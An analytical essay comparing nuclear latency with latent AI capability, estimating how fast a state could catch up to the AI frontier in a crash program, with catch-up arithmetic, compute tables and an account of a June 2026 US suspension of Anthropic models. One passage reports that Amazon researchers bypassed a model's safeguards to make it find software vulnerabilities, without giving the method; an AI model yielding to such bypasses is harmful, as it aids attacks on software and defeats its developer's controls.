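# Latent AI capability: how fast a state behind the frontier could catch up in a crash program

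## Latent capability, from nuclear weapons to AI

A state has latent AI capability if it does not build frontier AI now but could do so within a foreseeable time after deciding to. The frontier is the level of the most capable AI systems in existence, including those that companies have not released. A handful of companies, almost all American or Chinese, work at or near that level. Many other states buy their AI from abroad but have money, engineers and heavy industry, which may or may not be enough to build frontier AI quickly if they had to.

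Governments that depend on foreign AI need to know how fast they could catch up with the frontier if the supply stopped. Governments that negotiate limits on AI need to know how fast a state that stays outside the agreement, or leaves it, could reach the forbidden capability. Both need an estimate in months, counted from the political decision to start. The estimate should assume a crash program, meaning a state-directed effort that puts speed above cost and uses emergency powers, as in wartime.

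No state behind the frontier has yet run a crash program to catch up in AI. The closest precedent is nuclear weapons, where analysts have spent decades estimating how fast states without them could build them. They call this potential nuclear latency.

### Nuclear latency

In a talk on his book *Influence Without Arms* (2024), Fuhrmann defined latent nuclear powers as countries that have "the technological capacity to build nuclear weapons if they wanted to" but have so far decided against it. The book's examples include Brazil, Germany and Japan.

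The test for whether a state meets this definition follows from the steps in making a bomb. The state has to obtain fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes), turn it into a weapon, and fit the weapon to a missile or an aircraft. In the book's first chapter, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann calls the first step by far the most difficult. Enrichment plants do it by raising the proportion of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium, and reprocessing plants do it by separating plutonium from fuel that a reactor has burned. Civilian nuclear industries use both kinds of plant, so a state can run them openly to support its electricity supply.

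Such plants take a long time to master. Countries needed about six years on average to show that they could enrich or reprocess at all, and ten to produce significant quantities. Eighteen countries tried gas centrifuges, the enrichment method that states suspected of seeking a bomb have favored in recent years, and only seven succeeded. Those seven took ten years on average to reach a first demonstration plant and fifteen to reach a large one, though Iran took twenty-one. Fuhrmann concludes that a state with working plants may have a head start of more than two decades over one that starts from nothing.

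Earlier researchers had measured latency by general industrial strength. In 1984, the political scientist Stephen Meyer used ten indicators, including steel production, electricity capacity, nitric acid output and the supply of chemical engineers. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, object that a later index of the same type gave Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela the highest possible score for 2001, although none of them could make fissile material. The CIA had avoided this mistake in 1958, when it judged that France, Canada and Sweden were the only non-nuclear countries that could obtain a bomb within five years. It based that judgment on their access to fissile material and gave little weight to their broader industry.

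But enrichment and reprocessing plants are a better guide to ordinary programs than to crash programs. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the United States had made little progress on enrichment or reprocessing, yet it had a deliverable weapon by July 1945. Fuhrmann thinks that a highly industrialized state without any such plant might now need less than a year if it made the bomb its top national priority. He gives no calculation for that figure, which is hard to reconcile with an average of ten years. Presumably the averages are longer because many of the countries behind them were poor, worked in secret, or could not buy what they needed, and few treated the matter as a wartime emergency.

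Urgency alone does not guarantee success either. Iraq had spent much of the previous decade building up its nuclear infrastructure when it launched a crash program in August 1990, immediately after invading Kuwait. It hoped for a crude bomb by April 1991, but an American-led coalition defeated it several weeks before then. Fuhrmann finds it unclear whether Iraq would have succeeded with a few more months.

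The number of latent nuclear states depends on how latency is defined. Fuhrmann's book, as described in Lodgaard's review, distinguishes two levels. Partial latency is the ability to produce laboratory quantities of fissile material, measured in grams. Full latency is the ability to produce enough for at least one bomb. Thirteen countries stopped at partial latency, ten stopped at full latency, and another ten built weapons. The total of 33 matches the number of countries in Fuhrmann's database of about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites.

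Other counts differ a little. Fuhrmann and Tkach counted 31 countries for 1939 to 2012, and Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, counted 32 that have ever had an operational enrichment or reprocessing capability. Including every country with any civil nuclear program would raise the total to as many as 69. The lower totals are all cumulative, so they include countries that have since shut their plants. The number of countries with plants in operation peaked at 22 in 1987.

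### Japan as the standard case

Japan has ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its facilities, and no credible analyst believes that it has a bomb. But Japan also owns separated plutonium, which the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) put at about 44.4 tons at the end of 2025, with 9.9 tons in Japan and 34.5 tons abroad. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly the amount that one bomb requires, so the domestic stock alone would in theory be enough for more than a thousand bombs.

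The foreign portion comes from spent fuel that Japan sent to Britain and France for reprocessing, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. Japan recovered no more plutonium in 2025. Its key reprocessing plant, at Rokkasho in the north of the main island, is still unfinished after repeated delays, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026). Japan's position therefore depends for now on plutonium it accumulated in earlier years.

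Even in this well-documented case, estimates of how long Japan would need to build a bomb vary widely. The US Defense Intelligence Agency said in 1999 that Japan could have at least a crude device within one year. Fuhrmann notes that some analysts consider two years more reasonable, while others say less than six months. These estimates differ by a factor of four or more, although the principles of the device have been known since 1945 and Japan publishes its plutonium inventory every year. Frontier AI has neither advantage, so estimates of how fast a state could catch up are unlikely to be more precise.

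### Latency, hedging and a weapons program

Latency describes what a state is able to build, whether or not it intends to build it. A country can acquire nuclear latency as a by-product of developing nuclear power for cheap electricity.

Hedging adds a purpose to latent capability. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite used the term "nuclear hedging" for a national strategy between pursuing weapons and rolling a program back. In Fuhrmann's version, a hedging state has not decided to build a bomb, but it develops nuclear technology to shorten the time it would need for one because it knows its security might suddenly worsen. He puts Brazil, Germany, Japan and Spain in this group.

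Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, considers a state to have a dedicated nuclear weapons program when its political leaders have decided to develop the bomb, the work is a high national priority with broad domestic support, and nobody intends to reverse course. The American Manhattan Project during the Second World War and Iraq's program under Saddam Hussein in the 1980s both fit this description.

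The same plant can serve any of these aims, as far as an outsider can tell. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that the IAEA cannot rely on technical data alone to estimate a country's breakout time, meaning how long the country would need to reach a forbidden capability after breaking or leaving an agreement. It argues that inspectors must also judge intent, using intelligence and knowledge of the region's politics. Fuhrmann's comparison of Argentina and Belgium in the early 1980s shows how much perceptions of a country can differ from its actual capability. The two would have needed about the same time to build a bomb, and Belgium might well have been faster. Yet other governments were alarmed by Argentina, which had an active enrichment program, and not by Belgium, which had closed its reprocessing plant in 1974.

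The same distinctions apply to AI, though the boundary between latency and hedging is less clear. A country may build many data centers because its banks and hospitals want cloud services, and so acquire part of a latent capability without its government planning to. If the government funds a national computing center so that it can train its own models if foreign supply fails, it is hedging. If it orders an all-out effort to catch up with the frontier, it has started a crash program.

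### What goes into a frontier model

An AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A training run sets these numbers. During the run, software works continuously for weeks or months on many thousands of specialized chips, repeatedly adjusting the numbers so that the model does better on its data. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in it. Compute means computing capacity, and can refer to either a number of chips of a stated type or a number of operations performed.

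The chips sit in data centers, which need cooling and a lot of electricity; the largest use as much as a city. The data include text, computer code and images, and increasingly practice problems whose answers a machine can check. Researchers choose the model's design, the mixture of data and the sequence of training stages. They cannot predict from theory which choices will work, so they test many in smaller experiments before committing to a large run. These experiments use a substantial part of the compute.

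Training produces a file of parameters. The developer can keep the file private and sell access to the model, or publish the file so that anyone can download and run the model, which is then called open-weight. Other developers can also learn from a private model through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### AI latency as a policy for Europe

In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (May 2026), Ward-Jackson and McBride apply the idea of latent nuclear capability to AI. They regard competition at the frontier as out of Europe's reach because of the capital, energy and research it demands. They cite an estimate that a sovereign European digital stack, with every layer of the technology in European hands, would take $300 billion and a decade. They accept the economics of the opposite policy, which is to adopt the best foreign AI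 and concentrate on using it well, but point out that it leaves Europe with no fallback if a crisis interrupts access.

Their middle course is "AI latency": the capacity to build a "good enough" model rapidly in a crisis. Japan's nuclear position is their main precedent, and they compare the arrangement to the surge capacity that arms industries keep for wartime. It would have five elements:

1. A flagship program in a permanent laboratory that distills, fine-tunes and repeatedly adapts the leading open-weight models. They point to SEA-LION, a state-backed program in Singapore that builds on Llama, from the American company Meta, and Qwen, from China's Alibaba.
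2. Investment in strategic datasets and shared computing infrastructure, so that serious training can take place on European soil.
3. A pool of people who know the whole process, from data engineering to evaluation and deployment, and who already work with one another.
4. Open-source capability inside the participating governments, which would commit to buying some open-source AI and would practice switching from one model supplier to another.
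5. Agreement on when to activate all this. The participants would settle beforehand which events count as a crisis, for example sudden export restrictions, and would need an equivalent of Article 5 of the NATO treaty, the mutual defense clause.

Ward-Jackson and McBride do not expect all of Europe to agree, so they propose a coalition of willing countries. To join, a country would need to bring a national laboratory, a strong company or some equivalent. For France they suggest the model developer Mistral, for Britain an enlarged version of the government's Incubator for AI or its AI Security Institute, and for Germany the Sovereign Tech Agency. The German suggestion makes the requirement fairly easy to meet, since they say the agency excels at software maintenance.

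The proposal is sensible as a plan for a cut-off, and its requirement for an agreed trigger addresses a real danger, since a coalition could lose months arguing over whether there is a crisis. But Ward-Jackson and McBride do not specify how many chips the build-up would need, how capable the model would have to be, or how long it would take to finish after the trigger.

They also openly aim below the frontier. That makes the task much easier, because a state that adapts a downloaded model does not have to pay for the original training run. To reach the frontier, a state must train models at the leaders' scale, with data and methods that the leaders mostly keep to themselves. A team that has spent years adapting Llama and Qwen would bring useful skills to that work, but it would not have kept tens of thousands of chips working together for months, or paid for the failed experiments that come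 first.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear latency and AI latency both describe a state that lacks a capability, has a civilian industry it could repurpose to acquire it, and would face a delay between the decision and the result. The two differ in several ways that change the estimate of that delay.

The threshold for becoming a nuclear power is fixed, while the AI frontier keeps moving. A state that built a weapon like the one that destroyed Hiroshima would become a nuclear power today, even though modern warheads are much larger. In AI, if a state starts a crash program 24 months behind the leaders and progresses twice as fast as they do, it takes 12 months to reach the level they had when it started. The leaders are then 12 months further ahead, so it needs another 12 months to catch up. In general, a state that starts L months behind and progresses r times as fast as the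 leaders needs L/r months to reach their starting level and L/(r − 1) months to catch up. If r is 1, it never catches up. A constant r is a generous assumption, because progress should be faster early on, when the state can use methods or weights that others have published, than near the frontier.

This difference shrinks if the state wants a specific capability from its AI, such as finding the flaws in its own networks. The state then has a fixed threshold to reach, as it would with a nuclear weapon, and the leaders' progress matters only if it makes the networks harder to defend. That threshold may still be hard to observe, a problem that Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists among the first limits of the nuclear analogy. Seismometers around the world can detect a nuclear test, but the best AI system may be one that its developer has not announced,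 in which case the follower cannot know exactly what it has to match.

Fissile material can also be stored for decades. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a state can recover it long before it is needed, although stored plutonium slowly accumulates by-products that make it more awkward to handle. AI chips become outdated even before they wear out, because each new generation performs more operations for the same money and electricity. A stock that could have supported a frontier training run when it was new soon supports only a fraction of one, so chips kept in a warehouse would become less useful as a reserve every year. A more sensible reserve is a fleet of chips in commercial use, which its owners have their own reasons to renew and which the state could take over in an emergency. Ward-Jackson and McBride make the related point that investments in latent AI capacity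 are not idle reserves.

Nuclear and AI latency also differ in who owns the critical equipment. Japan operates its own nuclear plants and holds nearly ten tons of plutonium at home. A latent AI state usually has to buy its chips from a few foreign firms. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the chips that train frontier models, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them. Those firms' governments can stop deliveries through export controls, the rules on which chips, machines or models firms may supply abroad. A state can therefore rely much more on the chips it already has when a crisis begins than on those it has ordered.

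Nuclear latency has also depended on foreign suppliers, so the contrast with AI is one of degree. In the 1970s South Korea tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France, and the American ambassador in Seoul wanted the Koreans to understand that far more than nuclear support was at stake. South Korea still has no large enrichment or reprocessing plant. Japan keeps more than three quarters of its separated plutonium in Britain and France, so it could not simply collect the material for a weapons program. A state that rents computing capacity in another country's data centers is in much the same position.

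The difference that favors the follower is that a trained AI model can be copied. Each bomb needs its own fissile material, but model weights are a file, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run as many copies as the chips allow without repeating the training. A state behind the frontier can therefore start from the best open-weight model on the day it decides to catch up, and it can try distillation or theft to narrow the gap further.

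A state that copies a model gets only that version of it. To build the next model, the state still needs the experiments behind the copied one and the people who learned from them. It also still needs many chips to run the copy for a whole government or economy.

Ranking countries by broad indicators would repeat a mistake of the older nuclear indexes. An index based on wealth, universities and electricity output would count dozens of states as latent AI powers, much as steel and nitric acid once put Colombia and Peru on the nuclear list. The closest counterpart to an enrichment plant is probably a large stock of modern chips in working data centers on the state's own territory, together with a team that has carried out large training runs. But nuclear scholars chose their measure using a long record of successes and failures, and there is no such record for states that started behind in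 AI and mobilized. Any estimate therefore has to be built from its parts, beginning with what the state is trying to achieve.

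## What starts the program, and what it must reach

How long a crash program takes depends on the level it has to reach, and the event that starts the program largely decides that level. Three events seem most likely to make a government order one:

- Foreign companies stop supplying its country with AI. It then needs a model good enough to replace what it has lost.
- It concludes that it is losing a race. It then has to match leaders who are still advancing.
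- An agreement to restrain AI collapses. The leaders stood still while it held, so the state starts out chasing a frozen frontier.

The time needed depends heavily on the target. A state that is 12 months behind and advances one and a half times as fast as the leaders needs 24 months to catch them if they keep advancing, and eight months if they stop. A state that only needs a substitute for a foreign service may be able to download one on the first day.

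### The cut-off of June 2026

Foreign supply has already stopped once, for less than three weeks. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted organizations for cyberdefense.

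Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed online. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

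The government acted after learning of a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. In *The Moonshot* (2026), Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, describes the cut-off as collateral damage from a domestic dispute about cybersecurity and thinks the decision had little to do with other countries. If he is right, a state can lose its supply even if it has no dispute with Washington to settle.

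A state behind the frontier may also get no warning of a cut-off. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) recounts that shortly before the cut-off, the White House had issued an executive order that explicitly barred mandatory licensing of AI models. Less than two weeks before the cut-off, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

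The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Mythos 5 went first to a set of American organizations. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it had promised the government expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, at the government's request. That restriction ended too, but the government had shown that it could decide who gets a new American model and when.

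### How allied governments reacted

Most serving officials chose their words carefully. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes a European Commission spokesperson as saying that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada and others would be at fault if they did not now build more of their own and diversify. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that President Macron promoted a joint French and Indian effort. France cited the cut-off when it announced that it would replace the American data firm Palantir with a domestic supplier. Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions. Chandler (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign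 AI' Strategies*, cited reports that the Trump administration would not restore British access.

Politicians out of office were blunter in the first-day statements that Rennolds (2026) collected in *'Wake-up call'*. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, wrote that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight", and the Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders wanted access to Fable 5 restored and faster work on Dutch models. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* describes the cut-off as strengthening ambitions of AI sovereignty that many governments already had.

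None of these governments ordered a crash program. Access returned after 18 days, before any of them had to decide whether to, and the practical damage in the meantime was modest. A week into the episode, AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) explained why. GPT-5.5 was comparable to Fable 5 and still on sale, and open-weight models were only months behind. European administrations had not yet built American models deeply into their work. Most users choose a model by task and price, so they could switch, though the article makes an exception for some kinds of cyberdefense.

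A wider cut-off would leave fewer substitutes than the June order, which covered two models from one company. If Washington stopped every American developer from serving a country, that country would lose GPT-5.5 as well as Fable 5 and fall back on open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese. The think tank ORF Middle East judges that these models are now sufficient for most business uses. Alex Stamos, security chief of the firm Corridor, says some companies came to a similar view in June and rushed to sign backup contracts with suppliers of open-weight models outside the United States.

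After a cut-off, the state needs AI good enough for what its hospitals, banks and ministries were already doing with it. That target is roughly fixed, except in cyberdefense, where attackers may be using the newest models.

### Running a model and making one

A government that replaces a foreign AI service with a downloaded model has learned to run a model, which is much easier than making one. *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also release the training data and code so that others can study and reproduce the model.

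Nearly all the strong open models are only open-weight. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source. Some models below the frontier are exceptions. A public consortium in Switzerland, for example, trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. The people who built it have been through the whole process, which a team that downloads Kimi has not.

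A state that only wants to run a model waits mostly for chips, but it also needs engineers who can keep a large service running. The developer cannot take back a model that the state has already downloaded, though it can withhold the next version.

Recent open-weight models are about three to six months behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. An index from the research group Epoch AI, quoted in Mozilla's September edition, puts open-weight models about four months behind on average. Mozilla's own calculation gives 4.4 months, using data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person.

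These lags probably understate the distance to the true frontier, because they compare public models only with other public models. Anthropic showed the first Mythos model to selected organizations in April 2026 and put a model of the same class on general sale in June. A follower that compared itself with public models in May would have missed at least that much progress, and companies also use new models internally before any outsider sees them. Adding two months would put Kimi about five months behind instead of three, but the full correction is unknown.

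The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against measuring all past models on one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is a product of its era. They find that the newest open models can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth, while earlier open models could not. A single lag in months is therefore a rough summary, and for a state that cares about one capability, the lag on that capability is the one to use.

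Most importantly, the 93-day lag is specific to Moonshot. If Germany downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro, it can run a model three months behind the public frontier, but it does not gain Moonshot's ability to build one that soon after the leaders. A state that has never trained a large model may be years behind in making one.

### A race against a moving frontier

A government might start a crash program even though its supply is secure, because it fears what others will do with better AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from the Oxford Martin School, describes a dilemma in which states that adopt American or Chinese systems become dependent on suppliers who can exploit them, while states that hold back risk "weakness", a widening gap in economic and military capability. In Leicht's worst case, frontier systems give their owners a decisive advantage and leave everyone else at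 their mercy. A government that believes this wants to match the leaders, so a fixed target is no use to it because the leaders will keep advancing while it catches up.

The catch-up times are again L/(r − 1) months if the leaders keep moving and L/r months if they stand still, where L is the follower's lag in months and r its speed relative to theirs. For a state that starts 12 months behind:

| Follower's speed relative to the leaders (r) | Months to catch a moving frontier | Months to reach a frozen frontier |
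|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | never | 16 |
| 1 | never | 12 |
| 1.25 | 48 | 9.6 |
| 1.5 | 24 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 |

A small error in r causes a large error in the estimated time to reach a moving frontier. An analyst who assumes r is 1.5 when it is 1.25 will predict 24 months for a catch-up that takes 48. The same error changes the estimate for a frozen frontier by less than two months. A follower slower than the leaders can still reach a frozen frontier, but it falls further behind a moving one every month.

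Mozilla's figures for open-weight developers give one indication of the r a state could hope for. The length of task that models can handle has doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones, so on this measure open developers have moved about 1.4 times as fast. If both trends held, open models would close their 4.4-month lag in about 11 months.

Planning on that figure would be a mistake because it describes established laboratories with years of practice, and they can learn by distillation only while someone ahead of them sells access to a better model. Mozilla also notes that the gap resets with every release cycle, so a trend can look like convergence until the next closed model appears.

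A more general reason to expect a lower r is that AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that if the best AI also produces the fastest improvements in AI, the leader's advantage can only grow. Leicht makes the same point about coding agents, the AI systems that write and run a laboratory's software. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models to develop rival ones, so a new program would have to work with weaker agents than the companies it is chasing. If the leader's advantage from using better AI is strong, r stays below 1 however much the state spends. The measured lags of three to five months suggest this advantage has not been decisive so far, at least for Chinese laboratories.

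### A frozen frontier

No agreement currently freezes the frontier. If one did, a follower that also stood still would fall no further behind as time passed, so the lag, L, would have to be defined slightly differently, as months of progress at the pace the leaders kept before the freeze.

How much a state gains from the freeze depends on how soon the leaders resume work after the state does. If the leaders keep to the agreement while the state works outside it, the state needs L/r months to reach them. If everyone restarts on the same day, the frontier moves again and the state needs L/(r − 1) months. The most likely case is in between, with the state getting a head start of h months before the leaders react. If it has not caught up by then, it does so (L − h)/(r − 1) months after it started, so each month of head start is equivalent to shortening the lag by one month.

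With a lag of 12 months and r at 1.5, a head start of four months cuts the total catch-up time from 24 months to 16. With a head start of eight months, the state reaches the frozen frontier by the time the leaders restart. Early detection is therefore valuable to the leaders, because each month sooner that they notice and restart adds two months to this follower's catch-up time.

The lag might also be short. Open-weight models published before the freeze would remain in circulation, so if the best of them were three months behind the frontier when the freeze began, any state could start from that level years later.

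### Whether second place is worth having

All this assumes that a state knows what level of capability to aim for, and analysts disagree about whether anything below the frontier is worth paying for. Leicht thinks it is not. He criticizes the "fast follower" strategy of staying a steady few months behind, which Chinese companies and France's Mistral have tried with varying success.

Leicht argues that a state-funded fast follower makes no sense in either of two possible futures. In one, the US government locks the best systems away, so a follower can neither distill them nor observe what they do. Those systems decide economic and military contests, so having the second-best doesn't help. In the other, access stays open, and a state would do better to import the best models and spend its money on using them well. Leicht concedes that fast followers weaken the American developers' bargaining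 position a little, provide secure access for uses that don't need frontier models, and let users train a model further on data they would not share. He would encourage them through ordinary economic policy, without a consolidated national project.

The weak point is that a government has to choose before it knows which future it will get. June 2026 matched neither one. The best models were unavailable for 18 days and then came back, and close substitutes stayed on sale throughout. A domestic follower insures against episodes like that, perhaps longer ones, and can be worth having even if the government would prefer never to use it.

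*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two co-authors, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) treats the value of second place as variable. It calls the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". Combining this premium with the speed of frontier progress gives four scenarios: Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Chokepoint World.

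Chokepoint World, with fast progress and a large premium, is close to Leicht's locked future. Large amounts of compute bring dramatic gains, laboratories block distillation and keep their methods secret, and Washington has the motive and the means to restrict the best systems. The authors see the beginnings of such a regime in the June order. They advise some states in that world to hold a position in the AI supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. They also warn that the world may move from one scenario to another, so a state that prepared for a small premium could find its substitute is no longer good enough.

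Cristina Caffarra, an economist with experience of competition litigation, disputes that states need the frontier at all. *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) responds to a different essay by Leicht, which proposes that European industry integrate closely with American frontier models. She objects that the evidence that those models are better than small, specialized ones comes from the frontier laboratories' own announcements, and she rejects the label "middle power" because she thinks it makes Europe a supplicant. A month later, in *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026), she added that open-weight models have significantly narrowed the gap and that European firms are adopting them widely.

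Caffarra does not dispute that Europe needs compute, but she asks who should own it and whose models should run on it. Her argument about bargaining is useful even to readers who doubt the rest. Bargaining power depends on outside options, and a factory that has built its processes around one supplier's model has none. A decent second-best model is an outside option even if nobody ends up using it. Leicht accepts that such a model would strengthen buyers' bargaining power but thinks the effect is small, and neither of them measures it.

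Her argument is weaker on where the substitutes come from. If they are Chinese open-weight models, Europe depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish them, and her question about whose AI it is applies to those models too.

Much of the disagreement depends on what the state wants the AI for. AI that is behind the frontier is clearly useful for jobs with a fixed standard, such as processing tax returns or running a hospital's records, and these are the jobs a cut-off interrupts. It is worth much less in areas like cyberwarfare, where the result depends on being better than an opponent, and a government in a race is worried about those. Leicht's case is therefore strong when the state is in a race, but rather weak when it is responding to a cut-off.

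### Adding up the months

With a target chosen, the time to reach it can be built from a few parts:

**time to target = decision delay + the longest of (chips, powered sites, team) + experiments and training**

The decision delay is the time from the government's decision until someone has the legal authority and the money to place orders. If the count starts instead from the event that prompted the debate, the total also includes any months ministers spend arguing before they decide.

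Once the state decides to start, it can obtain chips, secure buildings with enough electricity to run them, and assemble a team at the same time. Full-scale training needs all three, so the slowest determines when it can begin. Suppose, for illustration, that the decision takes 2 months, chips 10, powered sites 14, the team 8, and experiments and training 9. The total is 2 + 14 + 9 = 25 months. Halving the wait for chips would not change that total, but finishing the sites three months sooner would reduce it to 22 months.

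The last part of the sum depends most on the target. It is close to zero if the state downloads a substitute, but if the state makes its own model, it is at least as long as one full training run and the experiments that precede it. Beyond that minimum, the catch-up arithmetic applies, starting from the gap when the set-up is complete.

That gap depends heavily on whether other developers keep publishing their models. For example, a state might need 12 months to set up and then advance at 1.5 times the leaders' pace, starting from the best open-weight model, which is three months behind today. If new open-weight models keep appearing at the same distance, the state starts three months behind and catches up six months later, 18 months after its decision. If publication stops on the day it decides, the state is 15 months behind when it is ready and needs another 30 months to catch up, or 42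 in all. Reaching a fixed frontier would take 14 months, though the last two months are probably too short for a full training run.

Publication could stop. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning open weights this summer but decided against it. Leicht guesses that a well-funded coalition would have a first, rudimentary model a few months behind the frontier within months of its first computing clusters coming online, and would deploy a frontier model about two years after the program starts. Two years is between the 18 and the 42 months, closer to the optimistic end.

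Renting compute can shorten the total time by letting the team begin experiments before the state's own sites are ready. Leicht proposes renting whatever chips the market offers and taking over government supercomputers from the researchers who now use them, so that work starts on the first day. In the illustration above, the team is complete six months before the sites are ready. If it does four of its nine months of work on rented chips in that time, the total falls from 25 months to 21. But if the state rents from American providers or in data centers abroad, the government that cut off its access to models may cut off that compute too.

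## Getting enough chips

The size of the training run sets the minimum number of chips a state needs. Four quantities determine that size:

**training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds**

Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so analysts usually assume that large runs use 30 to 40% of the chips' computing capacity.

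### One run on JUPITER

JUPITER, a supercomputer at the Jülich research center in western Germany, is a good test case because few publicly owned machines are larger. TOP500's *JUPITER Booster* ranks it fifth in the world in November 2026 on a benchmark for traditional scientific computing. According to heise online's *Jupiter Booster*, it has around 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with an H100, the AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Analysts now use the H100 as a unit, counting other chips as "H100-equivalents".

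Epoch AI puts an H100 at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If JUPITER did nothing but train one model for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% use, the result would be:

24,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Berg and Ho (2025) estimate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that Grok 3 took around 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so JUPITER would need about 480 days to train it.

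Published figures for JUPITER imply three or four times the rate per chip used above. Heise online reports a projection of over 70 exaflops (70 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) for AI work, and ParTec, a German supercomputing company, gives a theoretical peak of over 90, in both cases across 24,000 chips. A factor of two comes from 8-bit arithmetic, which training can use and which is twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic behind the figure of 10¹⁵, though less precise. The rest probably comes from a hardware feature that skips zeros, which training can rarely exploit. A run done entirely in 8-bit arithmetic would therefore take about 240 days, and one that mixed the two would take between that and the 16-bit time.

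Even 240 days is a long time for one run. A rival that starts a few months later, with newer chips and better methods, can finish first with a better model. This limits how long a run is worth continuing, so a state cannot make up for a shortage of chips by training for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs and thinks this source of growth could end around 2027.

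Grok 3 is also an old target. It was the first model known to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The largest training run with a public compute estimate is Grok 4's, also from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend had continued from Grok 4, the largest runs would now be around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

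| Training run | Size (FLOP) | H100-equivalents needed to finish in 100 days | Days on JUPITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 116,000 | 480 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 600 |
| Late 2026, if the trend held | 5 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 million | 6,000 |

These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization. The Grok 3 row is consistent with Colossus, the data center xAI built with over 100,000 H100s.

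The bottom row is much less certain, because the companies behind closed models have published little about their training runs since early 2025. Growth in the largest runs also appears to have slowed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies invested heavily in efficiency instead, and that observers did not judge Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. The world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, fewer than the trend would require. A frontier run now probably takes at least 5 × 10²⁶, and 5 × 10²⁷ is a high estimate.

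### Why one run understates the need

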